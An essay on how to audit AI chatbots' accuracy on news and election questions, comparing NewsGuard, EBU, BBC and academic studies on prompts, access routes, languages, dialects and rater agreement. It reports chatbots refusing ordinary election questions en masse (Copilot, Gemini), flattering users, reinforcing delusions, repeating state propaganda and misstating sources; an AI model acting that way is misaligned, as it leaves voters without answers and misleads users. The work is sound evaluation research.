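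One audit used 13 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Five were adapted from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that journalists had debunked, and five concerned obscure claims from Pravda sites. Researchers in Manchester and Bern typed the questions into the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, with four runs per chatbot in each city.

| | NewsGuard's monitor | Alyukov and colleagues |
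|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ten current false claims per edition | Kremlin-linked claims |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malign, in equal numbers | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | 10 or 11 | 4 |
| Answers per chatbot | 30 | 104 |
| What counts as a failure | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the claim |
| Result | 35% (August 2025), over 28% (January 2026) | 5% |

Only 21 of the 416 answers confirmed a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of those. Chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but used it to support the claim in only four. None of those 34 answers was to a question about a well-known claim. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly in data voids, or topics on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

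They also object that NewsGuard, in its March report, published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its provocative prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use chatbots to write false stories. It says it has seen all three kinds of user that its prompts imitate. It also expects replications to give different results, because it tests claims in the month they are spreading. By the time someone repeats the test, debunks have appeared online and the companies have updated their products.

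The Pravda report had been online for five weeks when Alyukov and colleagues tested questions from it, so chatbots could have found NewsGuard's own corrections. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because their obscure questions concerned claims too little known for anyone to have debunked. NewsGuard's own figure for Pravda claims had also fallen by May 2025, to 24% including non-responses (*AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025).

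The defence of the prompts is weaker. It shows that people with false beliefs or bad intentions use chatbots, but not that they send two thirds of the prompts, as they do in the test. That share strongly affects the overall failure rate. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit that tested Le Chat on ten false claims about the Iran war. Le Chat repeated the claim in reply to 1 of 10 neutral prompts, 6 of 10 leading prompts and 8 of 10 malign ones, and NewsGuard reported the average, 50%. If 90% of real prompts about such claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malign, the weighted rate would be about 15%. That estimate is also uncertain, because one failure in ten neutral prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

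*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a NewsGuard audit of voice assistants, shows the same pattern with more claims. It used 20 false claims and the same three types of prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini together repeated the false claim in 27 of 120 answers (23%). Malign prompts produced 19 of these failures, and neutral and leading prompts produced the other 8, out of 80 answers.

Alyukov and colleagues used only neutral questions, so their 5% is best compared with NewsGuard's results for neutral prompts rather than its averages. Le Chat's 10% on such prompts is fairly close, although the chatbot, the claims and the year all differed. Both also see data voids as part of the cause, and NewsGuard lists them among the chatbots' common weaknesses.

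NewsGuard's monitor can estimate how well chatbots resist new false claims under a fixed mix of prompts reflecting curiosity, error and deliberate misuse, which is useful to a company looking for weak points. It can't estimate how often answers about the news are false, although NewsGuard wrote in a 2025 press release that "AI Models Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time". The study by Alyukov and colleagues estimates how four chatbots answered 13 neutral questions on one day in April 2025. They call it preliminary and warn against applying the result to chatbot use in general.

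NewsGuard has since changed how it reports some results. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, left malign prompts out of their headline figures. They found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China claims in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. The failure rate also varied with the choice of claims, from 20% for claims about the West to 35% for claims about Taiwan. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" with other foreign propaganda in an experiment NPR ran with NewsGuard researchers.

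Leading questions can also come from honest mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news, such as who had said something. Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The real figure, 53%, came from a different organisation, so a model that chose 53% failed, even though its answer would have given the right percentage to someone who had merely confused the two organisations. Models did far better on ISD's leading questions, which concerned famous claims, so a result for one kind of false premise is weak evidence about another.

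Two of the researchers argue in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) that people often misremember names and mix up events. That is plausible, but nobody in this dispute has measured how often it happens. An auditor could start by drawing a few hundred prompts about news or elections from WildChat and counting how many assume something false. Until someone has done that count, it is safest to report results for neutral, leading and malign prompts separately.

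### Wording and follow-up questions

A chatbot may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, so an auditor should use several wordings for each fact. The auditor can describe a situation to a dozen people, such as having moved to a new county a month before the election, and have each person type what they would ask. This also keeps the auditor from putting the answer's key term into the question, as happened with ISD's direct question about Utah's four digits. If some situations have more wordings than others, the auditor should average the results within each situation first, so every situation counts equally.

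Researchers often add instructions that ordinary users wouldn't type. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of links, which made the answers easier to score but may have prompted the chatbots to search more carefully. Suzgun and colleagues began their questions with the date. They acknowledge that people's own questions lack this help and are phrased less precisely, so accuracy in real use is probably lower. An auditor can check the effect by sending some questions without the extra instructions.

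Most audits so far stop after one answer, but people often ask more questions. Auditors can use scripted replies, as standardised patients do, when a chatbot asks for missing details. They can also add one fixed follow-up, such as saying that a neighbour heard a different date, to catch a chatbot that gives the right deadline and then abandons it when the user objects. Raters then score the answer before and after the follow-up.

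Conversations with different chatbots soon diverge, and a follow-up that makes sense after one answer may be pointless after another. The first answer is therefore the fairest basis for comparing products, while later answers are more useful for finding out whether each product gets better or worse as the conversation goes on. Hagar provides software for testing this. It sends a model a scripted series of messages, either in one conversation or each in a new one, so a researcher can compare the model's answers to the same question when it is asked first and when it is asked fifth.

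### Keeping some questions secret

If a company corrects only the answers that an audit has tested, the next round will show an improvement that most users never notice. To detect this, an auditor can split the questions at random into three sets. One set goes into the first round and is public afterwards. Another goes into the first round but stays unpublished. The last stays unused until the second round. The results might look like this:

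| Set of questions | Errors in round 1 | Errors in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published after round 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Used in round 1 but unpublished | 20% | 12% |
| Unused until round 2 | – | 18% |

Because the split was random, the chatbot would probably have gotten about 20% of the unused questions wrong in the first round too. Its general improvement is therefore about 2 points, not 15. The drop to 12% on unpublished questions would suggest that the company had worked from its own logs. But with only 100 questions per set, chance could produce a gap of 10 points between two sets, so this test needs a large pool of questions.

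Errors on published questions can fall even if the company didn't target those questions, because a chatbot can find the correct answers by searching once they are online. But Full Fact still got misinformation from multiple models after it had published articles about the false claims.

Writing new questions for each round gives similar protection, but the rounds are comparable only if each has enough questions, drawn in the same way. Suzgun and colleagues asked each model 150 new questions a day for two weeks, and the daily accuracy of the top three models typically varied by 1 or 2 points. The results of NewsGuard's monitor, which used ten new claims per edition, moved by 15 points in a month.

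Secrecy also makes an audit harder to check. Alyukov and colleagues published all 13 of their questions, so anyone can judge whether they were fair. NewsGuard says it gives researchers recent claims and prompts on request, which is a reasonable compromise, but NewsGuard still controls who sees what. It also has a commercial interest. It says its data, including its catalogue of false claims, help to fine-tune AI models and build their safeguards. A company with access to that catalogue would have the claims on which the test is based.

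An auditor can keep questions secret and still prove later that they did not change. Before the test, the auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one letter is altered. Once the questions are retired, the auditor releases the file so that readers can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A company that wants to contest an error before then needs to see the question and the answer. The auditor should show it both and then move that question to the published set.

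## How should the auditor reach the chatbot, and as which user?

An auditor can use software to send questions to the model through an API, or have a person type them into the app, either logged out or logged in to an account created for the test. Real users can also ask the questions from their own accounts and share the answers with the auditor. The choice affects the results because it determines which parts of the product shape the answer and what information the product has about the person asking.

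### What each route costs and leaves out

An API is usually the cheapest way to run a large audit. De la Fuente and colleagues used one for five of their six models, at an average cost of 1.7 cents per answer for DeepSeek's model and 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5. At those prices, 300 answers to ordinary voter questions cost about $5 from DeepSeek and $52 from OpenAI. Their program also logged whether the model had searched the web. But the researchers chose the models' settings themselves, while voters use an app with the company's settings.

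An auditor who opens the app in a private browser window without logging in sees the real product as a new user would. States United did this with ChatGPT and Google's search summaries. This method is free but slow. If pasting in a question and saving the answer takes two minutes, 400 questions take more than 13 hours. The auditor also sees only the free version, without any stored notes about a user, and some products require an account.

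With a test account, an auditor can choose a paid model and build up a history. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants did the typing and copied 560 of ChatGPT's replies by hand to another model, which played the user. Software that operates a browser is faster. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used such software but limited it to 150 prompts every three hours, and paused for two hours after hitting a company's usage limit. At that pace, ten runs of 150 questions take 30 hours. The software can also fail when a company changes its website, and the terms of service may restrict its use.

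Donated answers come from real accounts with real histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US $12 an hour to paste prompts into their own accounts and copy the answers into a survey. The researchers used only 13 prompts because people had dropped out of longer surveys in a pilot. If the task took 20 minutes, pay came to about 31 cents per answer.

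The donated answers varied far more than API answers from the same models. When the researchers asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers but only 35% of donated ones. The users' histories or the app may explain this difference, because the researchers changed both at once. Sending the same prompts from new, empty accounts would have separated the two effects.

| Route | Cost | Scale | Realism | What it misses |
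|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Cents per answer | Thousands of answers a day | Low for the company's own app | Hidden instructions, filters, banners, memory |
| App without login | Staff time | A few hundred answers a day by hand | A newcomer using the free version | Stored notes, paid models |
| Test account | Subscriptions, plus staff time or software | About 1,200 answers a day at the pace above | A logged-in user with an artificial history | The variety of real histories |
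| Donated answers | Pay for participants | Many users, few questions each | Highest | Control over settings, and users who won't take part |

### Why the API and the app can disagree

When auditors use an API, they, not the company, supply any hidden instructions, and they can turn web search on or off. De la Fuente and colleagues turned search on to imitate the apps, but they warn that API answers may lack the apps' filters and election safeguards.

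A filter can block a model's answers before users see them. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot replied to many election questions with a stock message that it could not respond to the topic. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, a study by AI Forensics, examined the code of Copilot's web page and inferred that Microsoft had added a separate layer that blocked the answers. An auditor who queried only the underlying model would probably have received answers that Copilot users did not see.

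An API test also misses whatever the app displays around the answer, such as Claude's TurboVote banner. Copying text out of an app can lose material too. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges of Auditing* that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short preamble that users saw on screen. Auditors who use the app should therefore save a screenshot of each answer.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested five chatbots through APIs, but had to test Meta's by hand because Meta offered no comparable API. Analysts created new accounts and used a VPN to appear to be in each state. They typed in all 400 prompts and sent a reset command after each one, but could not tell whether it fully cleared the earlier conversation. The low score of Meta's Muse Spark may therefore reflect the model, the app around it or traces of earlier questions. If the analysts had also tested one of the other five chatbots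 by hand, they could have estimated how much the route affected scores.

### Studies that used both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues made the most careful comparison of apps and APIs so far. In spring 2026 they ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each question five times through the app and five times through the API. For each question, their software prepared all the sessions first, then sent the prompt to the apps and APIs within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to happen between the two.

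API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 2 points. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The seven systems' rankings on the two routes matched only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.52.

These figures may not apply to voter questions. The researchers turned web search off or told the model not to use it, and a chatbot often needs search to find a current deadline. They also could not confirm that each app ran the same version of the model as the API.

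Other studies have found that the app can do better or worse than the API, depending on the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or take their side. The apps were usually more sycophantic than the APIs. But when the researchers described the same quarrel from each person's point of view, DeepSeek's model told both people they were not at fault in 82% of cases through the API and 43% in the app. They also cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

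Kirgis and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in long conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. They compared the ChatGPT app with the API versions that OpenAI provides for testing how ChatGPT behaves. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, for instance by reinforcing delusions, and referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how readily models endorse pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher through the API than on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher on the web.

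The route also affects some parts of an answer more than others. Pu and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions to the ChatGPT app and to OpenAI's API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were about 40% longer than the API's and more often included a request for more information (76% of runs against 54%). With GPT-5.4, these requests were more common through the API (77% against 52%). The medical content differed much less. Two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question shared about 65% of their medical concepts when they came through the same route and 62% when they came through different routes.

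The choice of sources differed more. With GPT-5.4 and web search, two answers obtained by the same route shared only about 17% of their cited pages, and two obtained by different routes shared 11%. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT cited mostly editorial and review sites in the app but tended to cite manufacturers and brands through the API. An auditor who wants to know which sources people see should therefore use the app, even if API answers are accurate enough for other purposes.

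Some auditors try to rebuild the app by giving an API model the app's hidden instructions. Harvey and colleagues did this for Amazon's Rufus, using GPT-4o mini and instructions posted online as Rufus's own. The copy and the real product agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. That agreement is less impressive if both were usually confident, because they would then agree on most questions anyway. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not check its accuracy. They advise against relying on a copy if the auditor doesn't know the underlying model or the instructions, and recommend a small manual test of the real chatbot in any case.

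Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried published versions of the hidden instructions for five of their systems, and the average gap between API and app barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This average is larger than 3.4 because every gap is counted as positive, whichever route did better. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy either.

An auditor who can't ask every question through the app can send them all through the API and a random subset through the app as well. Suppose 12% of 1,000 API answers are wrong, and in a subset of 200 questions, 12 get a wrong answer only in the app and 6 only through the API. The app's error rate in the subset is then 3 points higher than the API's, so the best estimate for the app on all 1,000 questions is 15%. But that difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the app and the API may be equally accurate.

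### Does the language of the question matter?

How the auditor reaches the chatbot determines which product they test, but the answer may also depend on who seems to be asking. Auditors can test this with pairs of queries that differ only in the apparent user, sending the two at nearly the same time and in random order.

In 2024, AI Forensics ran a large test of how the language of a question affects Copilot's response. Stanusch and colleagues wrote 100 questions about that year's European Parliament and US presidential elections and translated them from English into nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and software put each version to Copilot twice. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election when they were asked in English, but only 23% when they were asked in Greek. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German.

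The researchers also compared the web versions of other chatbots, using a shorter list of prompts in five languages. Gemini blocked 98% of the prompts, while ChatGPT blocked very few. They did not compare apps with APIs. They used Dutch internet addresses wherever they could, so the results better reflect what a Greek speaker would see in the Netherlands than in Athens.

Three months later, the researchers typed 50 of the European questions into Copilot by hand in four languages. The rate had dropped to roughly 30% in all four, including English. The main test had used software, so the change of method may have contributed, but an update by Microsoft is a much more likely explanation for such a large drop.

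Stanusch and colleagues see blocking as a protection against false answers, so they consider the low blocking rates in Greek and German a failure by Microsoft. A voter who only wants a registration deadline may instead see the high rate in English as the failure, since English speakers were the least likely to get an answer.

In two 2026 audits, chatbots served Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, but only 55% were in Spanish. About two thirds of that drop came from answers that were correct but left out a deadline, an exception or a document. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was also higher, at 18% in Spanish compared with 12% in English. The gap was especially wide on whether people can vote by mail, where only 42% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage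 points fewer than in English.

Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices. The gap nearly disappeared on leading questions, where models refuted the false claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish.

The overall gap of 16 points comes from 900 answers in each language and is too large to be due to chance. The results for single models are less certain. Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each dropped by more than 20 points, Claude by 14, Grok by 10 and GPT-5.5 by 7. If each model's 150 answers per language are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 11 points for Grok and 8 for GPT-5.5, so either model may be equally good in both languages.

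Translated questions also have to match the originals. De la Fuente and colleagues asked in English whether people can vote by mail in Michigan and whether they must request a ballot before every election. The Spanish version included only the first question. This one mismatch can't explain a 35-point gap across ten states, but a bilingual reader comparing the two lists would have caught it.

Raters can see which language an answer is in, so they may rate one language more strictly than the other. To check this, the analysts reread 300 answers side by side, choosing the questions where the English and Spanish ratings differed most. Correcting only the most extreme cases tends to shrink the measured gap, so a random sample would have been a fairer check.

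In the IFPG audit, Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This comparison covers only four questions, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. It also combines chatbots with Google's search summaries, which don't appear for every search, so some of the missing answers may be searches where Google showed no summary. Separate figures for refusals, errors and missing answers would show what went wrong. Spanish speakers who did get an answer often could not check it in their own language, because only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

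### Dialect and typos

People also write the same language differently. Harvey and colleagues set out a procedure in five steps for testing whether a chatbot serves speakers of every dialect equally well:

1. Choose the chatbot and the route.
2. Collect questions that people would really ask it.
3. Rewrite each question in other dialects, and add typos or remove punctuation if the audit is to cover informal writing.
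4. Decide what counts as a good answer, and send all the versions.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects, and across combinations of dialect and writing style.

People who speak the dialect are the best at rewriting questions in it, but recruiting them takes time and money. Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a database compiled by 84 linguists. They advise against using a language model for this step because such models exaggerate dialects.

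To test Rufus, researchers started with questions Amazon had published as examples. They kept the standard American version and made versions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in steps, removing capitals, then punctuation, then adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, which they typed into the Amazon app from a new account, clearing the chat history after each one. They sent each prompt only once because Rufus consistently gave the same answer to repeated questions.

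Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Leaving out the verb "to be" had a particularly large effect. When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question omitted it, as questions in African American and Singaporean English often do, Rufus responded 69% of the time (25 of 36) by searching for other products instead of answering. This result is more useful to Amazon than an average for each dialect, because it identifies something the company can fix.

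The rewriting program left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, which makes a gap harder to detect, and changed some Appalachian ones so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. Harvey and colleagues caution that such an audit shows how a chatbot treats text in a dialect rather than how it treats the people who speak it. Auditors can partly address this by asking native speakers to check the rewritten prompts.

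### Location, subscription and account history

NewsGuard lists location, subscription and earlier conversations among the things that can change a chatbot's answers. Location is hard to isolate because the correct answer often changes with it. If users in Ohio and Georgia each ask about their own state, a gap in accuracy may only reflect Ohio's more complicated rules. The auditor should ask about Ohio from both places. Leaving the state out of some questions, such as "Where do I vote?", also helps because the chatbot then has to work out where the user is. De la Fuente and colleagues named the place in their questions, so their results give little evidence of how well chatbots do that.

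They also suggest that people without a subscription are more likely to get poor answers, because the models that cost more per API answer tended to do better. But they chose models that the companies offer free to consumers, so their data can't show whether subscribers get better answers. A better test would be to send the same questions from free and paid accounts on one product.

States United's test of account history failed because Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links partway through, on or around February 2, 2026. From January 28 to 30, answers in the private browser session averaged about 225 words. All 79 answers to the election sceptic's account came on February 2, 25 or 26, and all were lists of links.

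The researchers compared the lists of links from the two set-ups, which at least had the same format. The private session got an average of 1.6 links to state government websites, and the sceptic's account got 1.9. For links to unreliable or mixed sources, a category that includes YouTube and Reddit, the averages were 0.7 and 0.8. These differences are small, but the dates still differed, and we can't tell from the lists whether Google would have written a different summary for a sceptic.

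The private session also got written summaries again on some later dates, including February 10 to 12 and February 19. Nobody used the sceptic's account on those days. If the account had still received only links then, it would have been the likely cause.

Even if both sessions had run on the same days, any gap could have come from logging in rather than from the browsing history, because only the sceptic was logged in. The right comparison is with a second account of the same age and type that has an ordinary history.

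One account of each kind is still too few. Companies often test new features on some accounts and not others, so two identical accounts may get different versions of the chatbot. An auditor could create 20 accounts on the same day, randomly choose ten for visiting sceptical websites, and use the other ten to visit ordinary news sites for the same length of time. The auditor then pairs each sceptical account with one from the other group and sends the same question from both within a minute, in random order. The auditor should average the results for each account before comparing the groups, because even a hundred answers from one account show only how the chatbot responds to one user.

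Written profiles of invented users are a cheaper substitute for real users' histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo added such profiles to API prompts, and the recommendations usually varied even more than those in real people's accounts. An auditor who relies on these profiles may therefore overstate how much answers differ between users.

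## Who decides whether an answer is right?

Raters judge the answers that the auditor collects. Two careful raters can disagree about whether an answer is wrong, so the error rate also depends on the raters' instructions and on how the auditor settles disagreements.

### From reference answers to verdicts

The auditor should write the reference answers before anyone reads a chatbot's reply. A rater who reads a fluent answer first may look for a page that confirms it and stop there. Each reference answer lists the elements a good reply must contain, the official page that supports each one, and the date the auditor checked it. For the invented state with two registration deadlines, the required elements are the October 5 deadline for forms, the October 23 deadline for registering in person, and the proof of address.

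Outcome codes are the verdicts from which a rater can choose. If every answer gets exactly one code, the shares add up to 100%, and readers can work out the error rate by whichever criterion they prefer:

| Code | When the rater uses it | False answer? | Unhelpful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every required element is there and nothing is false | No | No |
| Incomplete | Nothing is false, but a required element is missing | No | Yes |
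| Outdated | A stated rule or date used to be right | Yes | Yes |
| Inaccurate | A stated rule or date was never right | Yes | Yes |
| Declined | The chatbot refuses or only refers the user elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Unsure | The rater can't decide, so a second rater does | – | – |

If an answer has two faults, it gets the code for the more serious one. Bad links and dangerous advice need separate yes-or-no codes, because a correct answer can include a bad link and an incomplete answer can include dangerous advice.

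The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has a much finer list in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which describes 38 ways an answer about the news can fail, 14 of them to do with sources. One is wrong scope, as when ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the figure for the UK and Europe together. Another is faulty logic, as when Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. This much detail helps a company fix its product, but 38 overlapping codes are too many for measuring an error rate, because raters will often pick different codes for the same fault and most codes will have only a few cases.

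Raters also need practice. They can each rate about 30 answers from outside the audit and compare verdicts, so that the auditor can clarify any rule they read differently. Someone who won't be rating should shuffle the answers and remove product names, logos and standard banners. Raters may still recognise a chatbot by its style. To check, the auditor can ask them afterwards to guess which chatbot each answer came from.

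A second rater should judge a random share of the answers, say one in five, without seeing the first verdict. If the auditor sends only the difficult answers to the second rater, agreement will look worse than it is. Experts such as doctors need a second rater too. The two raters then discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any that remain. The AI Democracy Projects used majority votes instead, which requires several raters for every answer. The auditor should keep the original verdicts and calculate agreement from those, because raters will agree on nearly everything after a discussion.

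### Whole answers and single claims

Most audits give each answer one verdict, and many fail the answer if anything in it is wrong. Under this "any error" rule, long answers fail more often than short ones, even if each claim is equally reliable. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, an answer with 5 claims fails about 10% of the time and one with 20 claims fails about 33% of the time. In practice, false claims tend to cluster in the same answers, so the failure rate rises more slowly with length than it would if errors were independent.

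Differences in answer length can distort a comparison if one false claim makes a whole answer count as wrong. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers to patients were about 40% longer in the ChatGPT app than through the API. If 2% of claims are false, going from 10 claims per answer to 14 raises the share of wrong answers from 18% to 25%, even though each claim is just as likely to be true.

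Raters can instead judge every claim and report the share that are false. This removes the penalty for length, but a serious mistake then counts for little in a long answer. An answer with the wrong deadline and 19 correct remarks about opening hours and parking has only 5% false claims, yet a voter who relies on it could still miss the deadline. Splitting answers into claims is also slow, and raters may do it differently. One rater might count "Register in person by October 23 with proof of address" as one claim, and another might count it as three.

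A good compromise is to score every chatbot on the same set of required elements from the reference answer and to record false statements about anything else separately. The auditor can then report how often a chatbot got the essentials right and how often it added something false.

Each added criterion gives an answer another chance to fail, just as each added claim does. Forum AI's 90% failure rate came from combining criteria in this way, and so did the main results of two large studies of news answers.

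### The BBC and EBU studies

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, asking them each time to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these chatbots from its website but let them in for the test. BBC journalists who knew the topics then rated the answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) lists seven criteria: accuracy, source attribution, impartiality, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, context, and how the answer represented BBC content.

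The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, from just over 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini. For example, Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service recommends ways to quit smoking other than vaping, but it does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* adds that 91% of answers had at least some issues, and that 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors.

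Both articles also give a 13% error rate for quotations, but in different units. According to Tobitt, eight quotes differed from the cited BBC page or did not appear on it, and 62 answers contained BBC quotes, which gives 8/62, or 13%. Research Live calls this 13% of quotes, but if some answers contained several quotes, fewer than 13% of the quotes were faulty.

The BBC and the EBU published a much larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots, starting a new chat each time. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. As in the BBC study, each prompt began with a request to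 use the broadcaster's own sources.

A group of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions, with the chatbots' names hidden. They had written and video instructions, with examples. The five criteria were accuracy (including the accuracy of quotes), sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context. For each one, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it.

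They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The table gives the share of each chatbot's answers with a significant issue. The facts column leaves out misquotations and uses the counts in the EBU's appendix.

| Chatbot | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
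|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. Its rate of these errors was 6 percentage points lower than ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the answers are independent. But Gemini misquoted people more often, and when misquotations are included, all four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of answers.

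Gemini's poor overall result, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, comes mainly from its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, which the EBU counted as a significant issue. In 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that included none to CBC. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request for a particular broadcaster's sources. If so, the 76% partly measures how Gemini handles an instruction that few ordinary users would type. The missing links are still a fault, because they make answers harder to check.

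Teams at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue the journalists reported had clear evidence and the right category. A central team then checked the data again. These reviews protect against false alarms, but the EBU does not describe a second reading of answers the journalists had passed, so the results probably leave out errors the journalists missed.

The EBU also gives no figure for rater agreement. Each journalist rated about 11 answers on average, and the line between "some" and "significant" left room for judgement. A journalist at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", when the source suggested a lack of "preparation". Another rater might not have objected. Differences in strictness affect comparisons between countries more than comparisons between chatbots, because every broadcaster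 rated all four chatbots but only its own set of answers.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome. They compete with chatbots for audiences, and Canada's public broadcaster is among several media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the chatbots' names keeps raters from favouring one over another, but raters could still be hard on all four because they knew that every answer came from a chatbot.

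For the BBC alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first study to 37% of 237 in the second. The margin of error for this drop is about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the organisers had to choose the questions further in advance for the second study, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly. On the other hand, the first study used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which may have given them an advantage. The EBU says it compared only indicators used in both rounds, but its first-round figure is the same 51% that the BBC had published using all seven criteria. The chatbots probably improved, but these data can't establish by how much.

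The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new round seems to have appeared by July 2026. That month, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), an article about an EBU event in Geneva, still cited the 45% figure. That figure describes products from the spring of 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o.

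### How closely do raters agree?

When errors are rare, two raters can agree on most answers and still disagree about most of the errors. Suppose they judge the same 100 answers:

| | Rater B: wrong | Rater B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: wrong | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Rater A: right | 4 | 87 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92 answers. But two people who each called 9% of the answers wrong at random would agree on about 84 of them, since 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836. Cohen's kappa, a measure introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

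κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had called 50 answers wrong and their disagreements had again split 4 and 4, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. The same number of disagreements lowers kappa more when errors are rare, because chance agreement is already high and leaves little room above it.

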